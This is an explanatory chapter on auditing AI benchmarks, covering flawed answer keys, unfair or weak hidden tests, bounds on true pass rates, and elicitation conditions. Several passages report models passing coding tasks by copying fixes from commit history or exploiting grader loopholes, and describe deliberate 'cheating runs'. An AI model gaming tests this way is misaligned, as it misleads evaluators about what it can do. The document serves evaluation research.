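FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days. The research group Epoch AI built it with funding from OpenAI. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced it in *FrontierMath* and reported that no model solved more than 2% of the problems. The quality control they described was better than that of most benchmarks. Mathematicians reviewed every problem, and others reviewed a random subsample again, finding errors in about 1 problem in 20.

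Later estimates of FrontierMath's error rate stayed close to that for more than a year. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Epoch AI gave the original estimate as 7%, knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, and assumed 10% to be safe. In January 2026, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI fixed two problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. One had a grader that had been rejecting correct answers from five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Epoch AI also corrected the wording of a public sample problem, on which several models had lost the point despite correctly answering the question as written.

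The estimate then jumped in May 2026, when a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably right. Human reviewers checked the flags, and in June Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a second version that addressed "small but critical errors" in 42% of the problems. This matches the counts in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 147 of the original 350. Tier 4 was slightly less affected, with errors in 19 of its 50 problems (38%).

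The most likely explanation for the difference is that the second reviewers missed most of the errors. Chance in the first subsample can't explain it. If 42% of the problems had been flawed and the reviewers had caught every flaw, even a subsample of only 20 would have shown one error or none about 3 times in 10,000. The early problems may have been better than the later ones, since FrontierMath grew after its launch, but this is a less likely explanation. Reviewers who read a finished solution tend to follow its author's reasoning, so they can miss a forgotten case that they might notice if they solved the problem without seeing the solution. Few benchmarks have anyone do this because it takes hours or days per problem. By 2026, models could do much of that work.

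The 2% figure from 2025 had a different weakness, since it counted only errors that someone had already found.

### What the errors looked like from outside

Before the correction, FrontierMath's flaws were easy to mistake for difficulty. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much of Tiers 1–3 was within reach of current models by counting the problems that any model had solved in any run. GPT-5 solved 29% of them in one attempt and 46% in at least one of 32 attempts, with each doubling of the attempts adding less than the one before. All the models together had solved 165 of 290 problems, or 57%. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. Epoch AI estimated that the share solved would level off below 70% even with unlimited attempts, and that, after allowing for errors, about 20% of the problems were likely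 out of reach.

A wrong key would produce the same curve. A model might solve a hard problem on its next attempt, but if the key is wrong, correct reasoning will be marked wrong every time. The later audit left 172 of the 300 problems in these tiers unchanged, also 57%. The match may be a coincidence, since models sometimes reach a flawed key and the solved problems weren't necessarily the unchanged ones. Even so, a good part of the problems that looked out of reach in 2025 were probably flawed. On the corrected Tiers 1–3, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in June 2026.

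Corrections alone could raise GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score from 35.4% to at most 71%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported the 35.4% on the old version, which had 48 private problems, so the model solved 17. The corrected version has 41. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 7 of the removed problems, its 17 successes would give it 41%. If it had also failed all 12 of the corrected problems and now solved every one, it would have 29 of 41, or 71%. To score higher, such as 30 of 41 (73%), it would also have to solve a problem that it failed before and that the audit didn't change. That could easily happen in a second run, but it wouldn't be an effect of the corrections.

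Models saturated Tier 4 soon after its repair. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* page, which draws on Epoch AI's data, lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 100% in late September 2026. As with MATH, the best evidence from scores that the answer keys are sound came only once the test was saturated. OpenAI has access to part of FrontierMath, which might make its model's result less convincing, but Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95%. Stewart (2026) mentions in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI has since started an initiative to audit benchmarks.

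### How much of Humanity's Last Exam is wrong

Estimates of the error rate in Humanity's Last Exam depend on the subject and on what counts as wrong. The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Ansari and colleagues looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, and found item errors in 86 of the 202 physics questions without images (43%). They cite both the FutureHouse audit and HLE-Verified, a 2026 revision of the exam on which models score substantially higher.

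The physics figure is higher partly because it counts ambiguous questions and missing assumptions as well as wrong answers. Neither figure applies to the whole exam. Physics makes up only 230 of the 2,500 questions, and the best score so far implies that at most about 26% of all questions are ones no model can get right. Some subjects must therefore have a smaller share of flawed questions than physics, or models are earning points on flawed questions, and probably both. HLE's builders kept questions that models had failed, which raises the share with wrong answer keys, so high error rates in some subjects aren't surprising.

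### What happens when auditors read only the failures

Reading only the failures saves a lot of expert time, but the results are easy to misread. In the four physics audits that worked this way, item errors explained 143 of 250 failures, or 57%. The known flaw rate of the tests is lower, at 28%, because the same benchmarks had 502 questions in all.

The 28% is a lower limit, because nobody checked the 252 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol passed. The model may have passed some of them by matching a faulty key. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have done this on UGPhysics, where it scored 86.5% on the original 100 questions and 90.9% on the 82 left after the audit. It earned about 74.5 points on those 82, so unless the original grader was more generous than the new one, the other 12 points came from the 18 discarded questions. That means Gemini matched the key on about two thirds of the questions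 that experts had judged faulty.

CMT-Benchmark also shows that the share of flawed questions isn't enough to tell how far a score is wrong. Reviewers checked the whole benchmark and found errors in 30 of its 50 questions. If no model could score on a flawed question, the highest possible score would be 40%. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 61%, so it must have earned at least a third of the points available on the flawed questions. A question can leave out an assumption that most physicists would make anyway, and a model that makes it will still get the point.

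The rule for choosing failures also matters. On HLE-Physics the reviewers blamed the model for only 8 of 98 failures, but those were questions that it had failed on every attempt. A question that it solves half the time would usually have dropped out of the audit as soon as it succeeded once. On the corrected version, GPT-5.6-Sol still fails 21% of its attempts. In the original results that would account for about 25 of every 106 failures, or roughly a quarter, compared with the 8% in the audit. (Some of these may be grader errors.)

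The remaining failures look like real weaknesses. Ansari and colleagues studied 45 questions that the model mostly failed even after correction. In one, it correctly calculated three symmetry factors (48, 16 and 128) but then added their reciprocals, when the question asked for the sum of the factors. In another, it accepted a claim about superconductivity that fails in a limiting case the question explicitly allows.

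### Dropping questions raises the score by itself

When auditors remove only questions that a model failed, its score has to rise, whether or not the questions were bad. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% (about 95.5 of 202 points) to 78.7% on the corrected version (about 91 of 116 points). Its points hardly changed, and almost all of the rise came from the smaller denominator. Deleting the same 86 questions for no reason would have produced the same 78.7%, so the rise can't confirm that the audit was right. The evidence for that is in the reviewers' reasons for rejecting each question.

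Removing flawed questions also changes what the test covers. Flaws may be more common in long, unusual problems, where writers have more chances to make mistakes and reviewers are less likely to notice them. The remaining questions would then be easier on average, and a high score would be weaker evidence that a model can do hard physics. Repairing the questions avoids this, and CMT-Benchmark kept 49 of its 50 questions that way. But a repair can also make a question easier, for example by naming a special case that the reader originally had to notice.

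Reviewers removed questions from four of the benchmarks because GPT-5.6-Sol had failed them, while flawed questions that other models failed and GPT-5.6-Sol passed stayed in. This gives GPT-5.6-Sol an advantage over the others on the corrected versions. When builders filter questions against a model, they put that model at a disadvantage. The remedy in both cases is to choose questions without reference to any one model's results.

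### Whether the experts were swayed

A fluent model answer next to a terse key can persuade a reviewer, especially a tired one. In the four audits of failures, the reviewers were physics PhD students who saw the question, the key, the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review. The response and the review could both have pushed them towards the same conclusion. On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, Ansari and colleagues asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution. This is a better safeguard, but each problem had only one reviewer. Reviewers could also use AI tools, though they were responsible for checking the results.

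Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 failures and chose the same label for 71% of them. Most disagreements were about whether the item or the grader was at fault, so they didn't affect whether the failure was attributed to the model. For 22 of the 196 failures (11%), one reviewer attributed the failure to the model and the other didn't. A third reviewer settled every disagreement.

HLE-Physics had 13 cases in which one reviewer blamed the item and the other blamed the model. Even if the third reviewer wrongly blamed the item in all 13, putting those questions back as failures would lower the corrected score from 78.7% to about 71%, still far above 47.3%. So these disagreements can't explain most of the gap. However, the calculation doesn't account for errors that both reviewers shared, for example because they had both read the same AI-written review.

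A direct test would be to mix in some questions whose keys are known to be right, each with a well-written wrong answer from a model, and count how often reviewers prefer the model's answer to the key. A second set, with deliberately corrupted keys, would measure how many bad keys they miss. This would take a few dozen extra reviews.

### Wrong scores in the right order

After correcting 42% of FrontierMath's problems, Epoch AI found that scores were higher across the board but that the ranking of models was similar. The equation from the first section explains how both can be true. If f is the flaw rate, p a model's pass rate on sound items and q its pass rate on flawed ones, then the gap between two models' scores is

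S₁ − S₂ = (1 − f)(p₁ − p₂) + f(q₁ − q₂)

If both models do equally badly on the flawed problems, the second term is zero. The better model still scores higher, but its lead is multiplied by 1 − f. With f = 0.42, two models that are 10 points apart on sound problems differ by 5.8 points on the whole test. Their order reverses only if the weaker model outscores the better one on the flawed problems by more than 10 × 0.58/0.42, or about 14 points.

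The six models that Ansari and colleagues tested on CritPt kept exactly the same order, even though every score rose by more than 20 points:

| Model | Reported score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.6% | 78.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 23.4% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 54.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 15.4% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4% | 28.2% |

The ranking is less reliable when a fault affects some models more than others. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol came last of three models with 26.5%, behind Fable 5 with 39.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 46.5%. After correction it came first with 90.2%, and all three were within 3 points of one another. A grader that rejects certain ways of writing a formula will penalise the models that use them, for reasons that have little to do with physics. Part of GPT-5.6-Sol's rise may also come from how the audit chose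 questions, though the reviewers removed only 13 of the 100.

A flawed test may be good enough for choosing between two models, provided their scores are far apart and the grader treats them alike. It is much less useful for finding out what models can do. A reader who took the 32.3% score on CritPt at face value would have concluded that the best models fail most research-style physics problems, though the ranking alone would not have misled them.

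### Auditing a random sample

A random sample avoids the bias of reading only failures, and it doesn't have to be large. If auditors check n items and find that a share f of them are flawed, the usual 95% error bar for scores, ± 1.96 √(f(1 − f)/n), gives these margins:

| Items checked | Margin if 10% are flawed | Margin if 30% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ± 8 points | ± 13 points |
| 100 | ± 6 points | ± 9 points |
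| 200 | ± 4 points | ± 6 points |
| 400 | ± 3 points | ± 4 points |

The margin of error depends on the number of items checked and hardly at all on the size of the benchmark, unless the sample is a large part of the benchmark. Checking 100 of HLE's 2,500 questions would be enough to distinguish a flaw rate of 10% from one of 30%. If auditors find no flaws in 100 items, the true rate is probably below 3%, by the same rule as for scores of zero.

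A reasonable plan for a new benchmark is to draw 200 items at random before anyone looks at model results. Two experts solve each item separately, without seeing the key, a model's answer or an AI's opinion, and record their answers. If both agree with the key, the item counts as sound. A third expert examines the rest and decides whether the error lies in the key, the wording or the first two experts' answers. The experts see the models' responses only after this review, and then check the grader's verdict on each one, passes as well as failures.

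The sample should also include the planted questions described above, because the formula covers only the luck of the draw and not the reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers catch a share t of the bad items and wrongly flag a share u of the good ones, the corrected flaw rate is

f = (flagged share − u) / (t − u)

Suppose reviewers flag 24% of the sample, catch 70% of the planted errors and wrongly flag 5% of the planted sound items. The best estimate of the error rate is then (0.24 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), or 29%. Missed errors can make an uncorrected estimate far too low. FrontierMath's first estimate came from a second review that found errors in 5% of problems. If the true rate at launch was already near 42% and the review wrongly flagged nothing, it caught only about one error in eight.

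The main obstacle is expert time. If two experts each spend two hours on each of 200 items, they need 800 hours before the third expert starts, and FrontierMath's problems take much longer than two hours. Builders without that much expert time could have models flag suspicious items first, as Epoch AI did, and have people check the flags. Experts would still need to work through a random sample of the unflagged items, since any errors there are the ones that models and authors are most likely to share. Finding no flaws in a sample of even 50 would put the flaw rate among unflagged items below about 6%.

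## Auditing coding and agent tasks, and bounding the true pass rate

A programming task has too many correct solutions to list, so coding benchmarks run each submitted program through tests that the agent can't see. An auditor has to work out which programs those tests would accept, whereas an exam question usually has one right answer, which the auditor can work out and compare with the key.

### How hidden tests grade code

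SWE-bench takes its tasks from real projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each task starts from an issue (a user's report of a bug or request for a feature) and the change the project's developers made to resolve it. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the change, and submits a patch (a set of edits to that code). The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets the point only if every test passes.

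The tests usually come from the same change as the developers' fix. The developers wrote them to check that fix, so the tests may depend on details that another correct solution wouldn't share.

Suppose the timetable team asks an agent for a program that finds the earliest arrival at the capital. The hidden tests call a function named earliest_arrival, but the instructions never mention that name, so a correct program that uses another name fails. The tests also expect the program to skip cancelled trains, which the instructions don't mention either. Both faults reject correct work. If none of the test timetables has a footnote about Sundays, the tests also let through a bad program that ignores footnotes. And if the finished program is still in the project's files, an agent can pass by copying it.

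In the score equation, q is the pass rate on flawed items. Strict tests and missing requirements lower q towards zero, while thin tests and leaked solutions raise it.

Both kinds of error occur in practice. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strictly they judged human patches. Some of the rejected patches were correct but badly written, so fewer than half of the passing patches were wrong. METR also had maintainers review failing patches on 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a patch the maintainers would have accepted. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high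 as 19%.

### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was already a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. In 2024, OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers on each, and kept 500 that seemed sound. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that 93 developers took part.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found material flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

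One of the strict tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for its diagram generator to show the types that programmers write next to variable names. The developers' fix happened to add a function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests import that function by name, but the issue doesn't mention it. A patch that draws the diagrams correctly but uses another name therefore fails with an import error before any test checks a diagram.

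A task from the mathematics library sympy shows the other common fault. The original change fixed three issues in one function, but the task description covers only the last. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

METR's one case in 27 and OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks in 138 are compatible because the two reviews assessed different things. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often missed and checked whether their tests or descriptions were at fault. METR checked whether a particular failing patch was good enough to merge, and a patch that fails an unfair test can still be wrong.

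The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could pass them and every other task were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The 93.9% that Press later cited is well above this ceiling. A model with that score must have passed about 52 of the 82 flawed tasks, or 63%, even if it passed every sound one. Before that, when the best published score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, progress might have seemed to be slowing because models had nearly run out of tasks they could pass.

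### Memorised and copied solutions

OpenAI attributes some of these passes to contamination, meaning the models had seen the tasks or their solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included this parameter and the correct suggestion that Django had added it around version 4.1.

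OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, changing its approach over 15 turns to draw out details they shouldn't have known. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of one task's description and fix, including line numbers, when given only the task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. OpenAI picked these examples because they were striking. They show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores.

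An agent can also find the solution during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro, the intended successor to Verified, from its coding index in June 2026. Some models had copied the fix from the project's commit history, the record of every change to the code. According to Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026), a researcher at the coding company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up an existing fix in 63% of its successes on Pro. With the history deleted and the internet cut off, its score fell by 14 points. For a high-scoring model, the successes that used a looked-up fix would account for far more than 14 points, so it could evidently solve many of those tasks without looking up the fix.

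Evaluators can prevent this kind of copying. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes running the benchmark without network access and removing all history after the date of the issue. Memorised solutions are harder to deal with, since nobody can delete them from a trained model.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro to be harder than SWE-Bench Verified and harder to memorise. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) explains that the 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences discourage AI companies from training on the code. On average, the reference solutions change 107 lines across four files.

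The builders also knew about the kind of fault in the pylint task. They added a list of requirements to each description and stated any function names the tests needed. Without these additions, GPT-5's score at its high setting fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. The builders attribute the fall to tests rejecting valid solutions, though having fewer instructions also makes the task harder.

In its February post, OpenAI recommended that developers report Pro scores instead of Verified scores, mainly because Pro seemed less contaminated. The same questioning method had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation on Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. This is evidence that the answers hadn't leaked, but it doesn't show that Pro's tests were fair, and the post reported no audit of those tests.

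OpenAI's audit came less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then examined the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents ran the tests and inspected each project's code several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming a view before they saw the filter's analysis, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

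The Decoder gives an example from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The task description specified a single space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed.

Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. Thin tests may be especially common among them, since an incomplete patch that passes looks like a success, which makes the fault hard for a filter to detect. The two reviews also differed most on thin tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

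Datacurve, which has a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, checked Pro's verdicts. According to ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026), it picked 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the task. Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* says that about a third of the verdicts were wrong, which matches the sum of the two percentages, so they appear to be shares of all attempts. If so, the tests understated the share of correct solutions by about 15 points (24 − 8.5). But Datacurve had a commercial interest in the result, and 30 tasks is a small sample.

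### Bounding the pass rate on sound tasks

On Pro's public tasks, the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, it is natural to ask whether the early score was low for that reason. The score equation gives a partial answer even though nobody knows q. Solving S = (1 − f)p + fq for the pass rate on sound tasks gives

p = (S − fq) / (1 − f)

Since q is a pass rate, it lies between 0 and 1. Setting q to 0 gives the largest possible p, and setting it to 1 gives the smallest:

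(S − f) / (1 − f) ≤ p ≤ S / (1 − f)

(If the lower bound comes out below 0 or the upper one above 1, 0 or 1 takes its place.)

With f = 0.30 and S = 0.233, the upper bound is 0.233/0.70, or about 33%. The model failed at least two thirds of the sound tasks, even if it failed every broken one. Broken tasks therefore don't explain most of the low score. For the model to have solved half of the sound tasks, at least 53% of the benchmark would have to be broken, far more than either review found.

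With S = 0.803, the lower bound is (0.803 − 0.30)/0.70, or about 72%. The pass rate on sound tasks rose by at least 39 points, from at most 33% to at least 72%. Sound tasks alone could earn a model at most 70%, so at least 10.3 points of the later score came from broken tasks. Broken tasks are worth 30 points in total, so the model passed at least 34% of them.

These results change little if OpenAI's estimate is somewhat off. The last row of the table treats every flagged task as broken.

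| Share of tasks broken | p at the 23.3% score, at most | p at the 80.3% score, at least | Broken tasks passed at 80.3%, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.4% | 32% | 73% | 28% |
| 30% | 33% | 72% | 34% |
| 34.1% | 35% | 70% | 42% |
| 39.1% | 38% | 68% | 50% |

The bounds assume that both scores come from the same 731 equally weighted tasks, and that every task is either sound or broken. They also assume that the estimate of f is about right for the whole set, including the tasks nobody reviewed. The pass rate p could still overstate how many tasks a model solves, because a model could pass by copying fixes from the commit history.

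Thin tests can't account for all the broken tasks that models passed. By the engineers' count, 65.9% of tasks were not judged broken, so a score of 80.3% includes at least 14.4 points from broken ones. Tasks whose main fault was thin tests could supply at most 9.4 of these. The remaining 5 points came from tasks whose main fault was something else, such as a strict test. A model can pass a strict test by guessing what the developers would have done, by remembering what they did or by looking it up. (Some of these tasks may also have had thin tests, since the engineers often found several faults in one task.)

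Scores have risen further since the audit. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro* page lists a five-trial average of 93.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. If 30% of tasks are broken, the model must have passed at least 90% of the sound tasks and at least 77% of the broken ones. Many of the tasks OpenAI called broken must therefore be passable, whether fairly or not.

The model's setting and the limits on the run also partly explain the early score. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at its medium setting, with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task. At its high setting, it scored 25.9% under the same limits and 41.8% in the main results, for which the paper mentions no spending limit.

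### A benchmark where the pass rate on flawed tasks is known

Auditors can calculate p and q separately if they label every task. Ding and Wu (2026) did this in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* for CyberGym, a cybersecurity test with 1,507 tasks. Each task gives the agent a description of a known vulnerability and the program that contains it, and the agent must write an input that crashes the program. The grader runs the input on the vulnerable version and on a later, fixed version. The agent gets the point if only the vulnerable version crashes.

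This rule can give credit for the wrong bug, because the two versions may differ in more than one repair. In a task about HarfBuzz, a text layout library, the intended bug was in the code that reads one kind of font table. The agent's input triggered an unrelated bug in the code for another font format, and it passed because the fixed version also repaired that bug. The rule can also reject correct work, because some of the "fixed" versions still contain part of the original bug. An input that triggers the remaining part crashes both versions and gets no credit.

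Ding and Wu first checked whether each task's description, official patch and two program versions matched the crash it was based on. A language model labelled every task twice, and experts settled the 107 cases where the labels differed. They found that 338 tasks, or 22.4% of the total, were inconsistent. In 205, the fixed version still contained a bug that fitted the description, and in 110, the description and patch both pointed to the wrong bug. The rest had misleading descriptions or unrelated patches. In a blind review of 90 tasks whose two labels had matched, human reviewers overturned the label on two.

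They then examined a full run by the model GLM-5.3, which passed 1,286 tasks (85.3%). It passed 1,052 of the 1,169 consistent tasks and 234 of the 338 inconsistent ones, so p was 90% and q was 69%. From the overall score and f alone, the formula gives a correct but wide range for p of 81% to 100%. Someone who assumed that no model can pass a flawed task would have calculated a p of 110%.

Ding and Wu also checked whether each passing input had triggered the intended bug. In 89 cases it had triggered another one, and in 10 the evidence was unclear. Counting only the confirmed cases lowers the score from 85.3% to 78.8%. Thirty-nine of the 89 came from tasks with no inconsistency, so repairing the materials wouldn't prevent every such case. But 20 other inputs reached the intended bug and earned no point because both versions crashed. A language model made many of these judgements and nobody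 has independently checked them, so 78.8% is an estimate.

### When flaws explain most of a low score

SciCode tests whether models can write code for scientific research. Each problem is a chain of steps, and the model writes a function for each one. The grader compares each function's numerical output with a reference answer. A problem counts as solved only if every step passes, so a benchmark error in one step is enough to fail a model that did everything right.

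By mid-2026 the best models all solved about 60% of SciCode's steps. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reworked the science behind all 65 test problems and found 263 defects, 192 of which caused the grader to reject correct work. It dropped one problem because the description didn't determine a single answer. The 192 defects affected 155 of the remaining 287 steps (54%) and 58 of the remaining 64 problems.

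The instructions for one image-filtering problem excluded frequencies exactly on a boundary, but the reference answer included them. Another problem required results to match to a relative precision of 10^−15, only a few times the smallest relative difference that the computer's standard number format can record, so a correct program could fail because of ordinary rounding. The most common fault was an unstated convention, such as a choice of sign, where the grader accepted only one of two equally valid options.

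The researchers repaired the remaining problems and ran twelve models on both versions with the same software. Scores on individual steps rose from 45–60% to 84–98%, and scores on whole problems from 9–27% to 69–92%. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Steps, before | Steps, after | Problems, before | Problems, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
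| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 21.9% | 76.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.2% | 84.3% | 15.6% | 70.3% |

The bounds would have given little warning of this. With f = 0.54, GPT-5.6 Sol's original score of 58.2% is compatible with any pass rate from 9% to 100% on sound steps. The bounds were much narrower on SWE-Bench Pro, where the flaw rate was smaller and the score was very low.

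As in the physics audit, the repairs may also have made some problems easier, though Hu, Deng and colleagues say the repairs preserve the difficulty. For four models, they traced all 164 newly passed steps to a documented correction, which shows that the corrections mattered but doesn't rule out that some of them gave hints. They also did all the reviewing themselves. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) offers some outside support, since it found contradictory instructions and tests too weak to distinguish between outputs in a separate sample of SciCode tasks.

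The repaired test is still hard when models can't read expert notes on the science behind each step. GPT-5.5's score on whole problems falls from 90.6% in the main results, where models have the notes, to 65.6% without them.

### Tasks that no agent has passed

The bounds don't help with a single task that every agent fails, so the task's author has to run controls. In their study of Terminal-Bench's third version, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues had records of 28,801 runs on 639 tasks, including three kinds of control. A reference run executes the task author's solution and should pass. An empty run submits nothing and should fail. In a cheating run, the researchers tell an agent to pass by any available route, to find out what the grader wrongly accepts.

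Applied in a fixed order, these checks identified the 26 faulty tasks among the 125 with no legitimate pass. The reference solution failed on 14, the computing environment caused at least half of the failures on 8, and agents could pass the other 4 only by tricking the grader. How many tasks count as candidates for real difficulty depends heavily on how much evidence one asks for:

| Evidence required, each row adding to the last | Tasks left |
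|---|---|
| No legitimate pass | 125 |
| Reference solution passes | 85 |
| Environment caused fewer than half of the failures | 79 |
| No proven way to trick the grader | 78 |
| At least two reference runs on record | 25 |

A working reference solution also doesn't show why the agents failed. They may have spent their time installing software and never reached the hard part of the task. The researchers left such cases undecided when the logs didn't show the cause.

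A pass rate reveals little about a task, as the submissions that reviewers rejected show. Agents passed 17% of attempts on tasks rejected as ambiguous, 18% on tasks rejected as broken or unpredictable, and 10% on tasks rejected because the grader was too narrow or the task too hard. Someone looking only at these rates could easily mistake an ambiguous task for a difficult one. Tasks with graders that agents could exploit had a pass rate of 41%, so a builder who discarded only easy tasks would have kept many of them.

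### Checks for an agent task

A task should have a reference solution that passes its own tests, but a broken task can also meet this requirement. Deng and colleagues ran the reference solution for every SWE-Bench Pro task several times and dropped any task that didn't pass consistently, yet OpenAI still judged about 30% of the tasks broken. The reference solution and the tests come from the same change, so the solution already uses whatever names and conventions the tests expect. The original pylint fix would pass this check too. A reference solution can even break the task's instructions. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes one, from an audit of Terminal-Bench 2, that was supposed to recognise valid internet addresses but accepted some with forbidden leading zeros. It passed because no test included such an address.

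A better check is to have several programmers independently solve the task using only its description. A reviewer decides which solutions are correct, and then the builders run the tests. If a correct solution fails, it means a test is too strict or the description omits a requirement. One or two solutions aren't enough, because if the tests reject a third of correct solutions, even three independent ones will all pass 30% of the time, compared with 4% for eight.

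To check that the tests reject wrong work, builders can submit solutions they know are wrong. The easiest is an empty submission. A more demanding check is to take the reference solution and break one stated requirement at a time. For the timetable program, one version would ignore footnotes and another would return the second-earliest train, and the tests should fail both. Builders should also try to pass without doing the task. Gabor describes a Terminal-Bench 2 task that asks an agent to recover lost changes to a website and merge them. The finished files were also in another folder, and the tests checked only the files' contents, so an agent could have passed by copying them without merging anything. This loophole remained even though the builders of Terminal-Bench 2 had spent an average of three hours reviewing each task and had set an agent to look for cheats. Builders therefore won't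 find every loophole with a few attempts at cheating.

The environment also has to give the same result each time. If it breaks in one run out of ten, a single run of the reference solution will miss the problem 90% of the time, so builders should run it many times. They should also pin the version of all the software a task uses. Hu, Deng and colleagues found 7 to 9 steps per model that failed only because of the version of a numerical library, and they now count a step as correct if it passes with either of two versions. Cutting off the network and deleting later history also reduce variation, since an agent that can look up the answer may do so on one run and not the next.

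Lue Chee Lip and colleagues recommend publishing the results of such controls with the pass rate. For each task that no model has passed, a benchmark's paper could list how many reference runs succeeded, how many independent solutions passed, which wrong submissions failed and how many agent failures the environment caused.

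## Running the test again with more time, tools and attempts

A benchmark with correct answer keys and fair tests can still produce a low score because of poor elicitation, so a score describes a model only under the conditions of the run. "The model scores 30%" is short for something like "the model scored 30% with one attempt per question, no tools, a limit of 50 tokens and an instruction to answer at once". Running the same questions under other conditions shows how much the original conditions lowered the score.

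### Changing one condition at a time

Suppose the timetable team got its 30% that way. It runs the test again several times, changing one thing each time and keeping the questions, answer keys and grader the same. The results are invented for this example.

| What changed from the first run | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a plain repeat) | 32% |
| The prompt shows a sample answer, "12:15" | 41% |
| The prompt asks for working before the answer | 12% |
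| The model gets a calculator | 33% |
| The limit rises from 50 to 5,000 tokens | 31% |
| The prompt asks for working and the limit rises | 68% |
| Five attempts per question instead of one | 31% on average, 47% with at least one right |

The plain repeat shows how much scores vary by chance, so the three-point gain with the calculator is very weak evidence that it helped. The sample answer adds about ten points, which suggests that the model was already working out those arrival times correctly but writing them in a form the grader rejects. A large gain from a tool would have meant that the model can do the task with that tool. Whether that counts depends on what the test is for, since a calculator is harmless in a test of reading timetables but would invalidate a test of mental arithmetic.

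Changing one condition at a time can also mislead. Asking the model to show its working lowered the score, because it hit the limit before it reached an answer. Raising the limit had no effect while the prompt still required an immediate reply. Making both changes more than doubled the score. The team should therefore finish with a run that combines the changes most likely to depend on one another.

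Evaluators should also develop their prompts on questions that aren't in the test. If someone rewrites a prompt 50 times and keeps the version that scores best on the 100 test questions, part of the gain will be luck. If none of the changes affects the score, the model may lack the skill, but the questions may also be broken.

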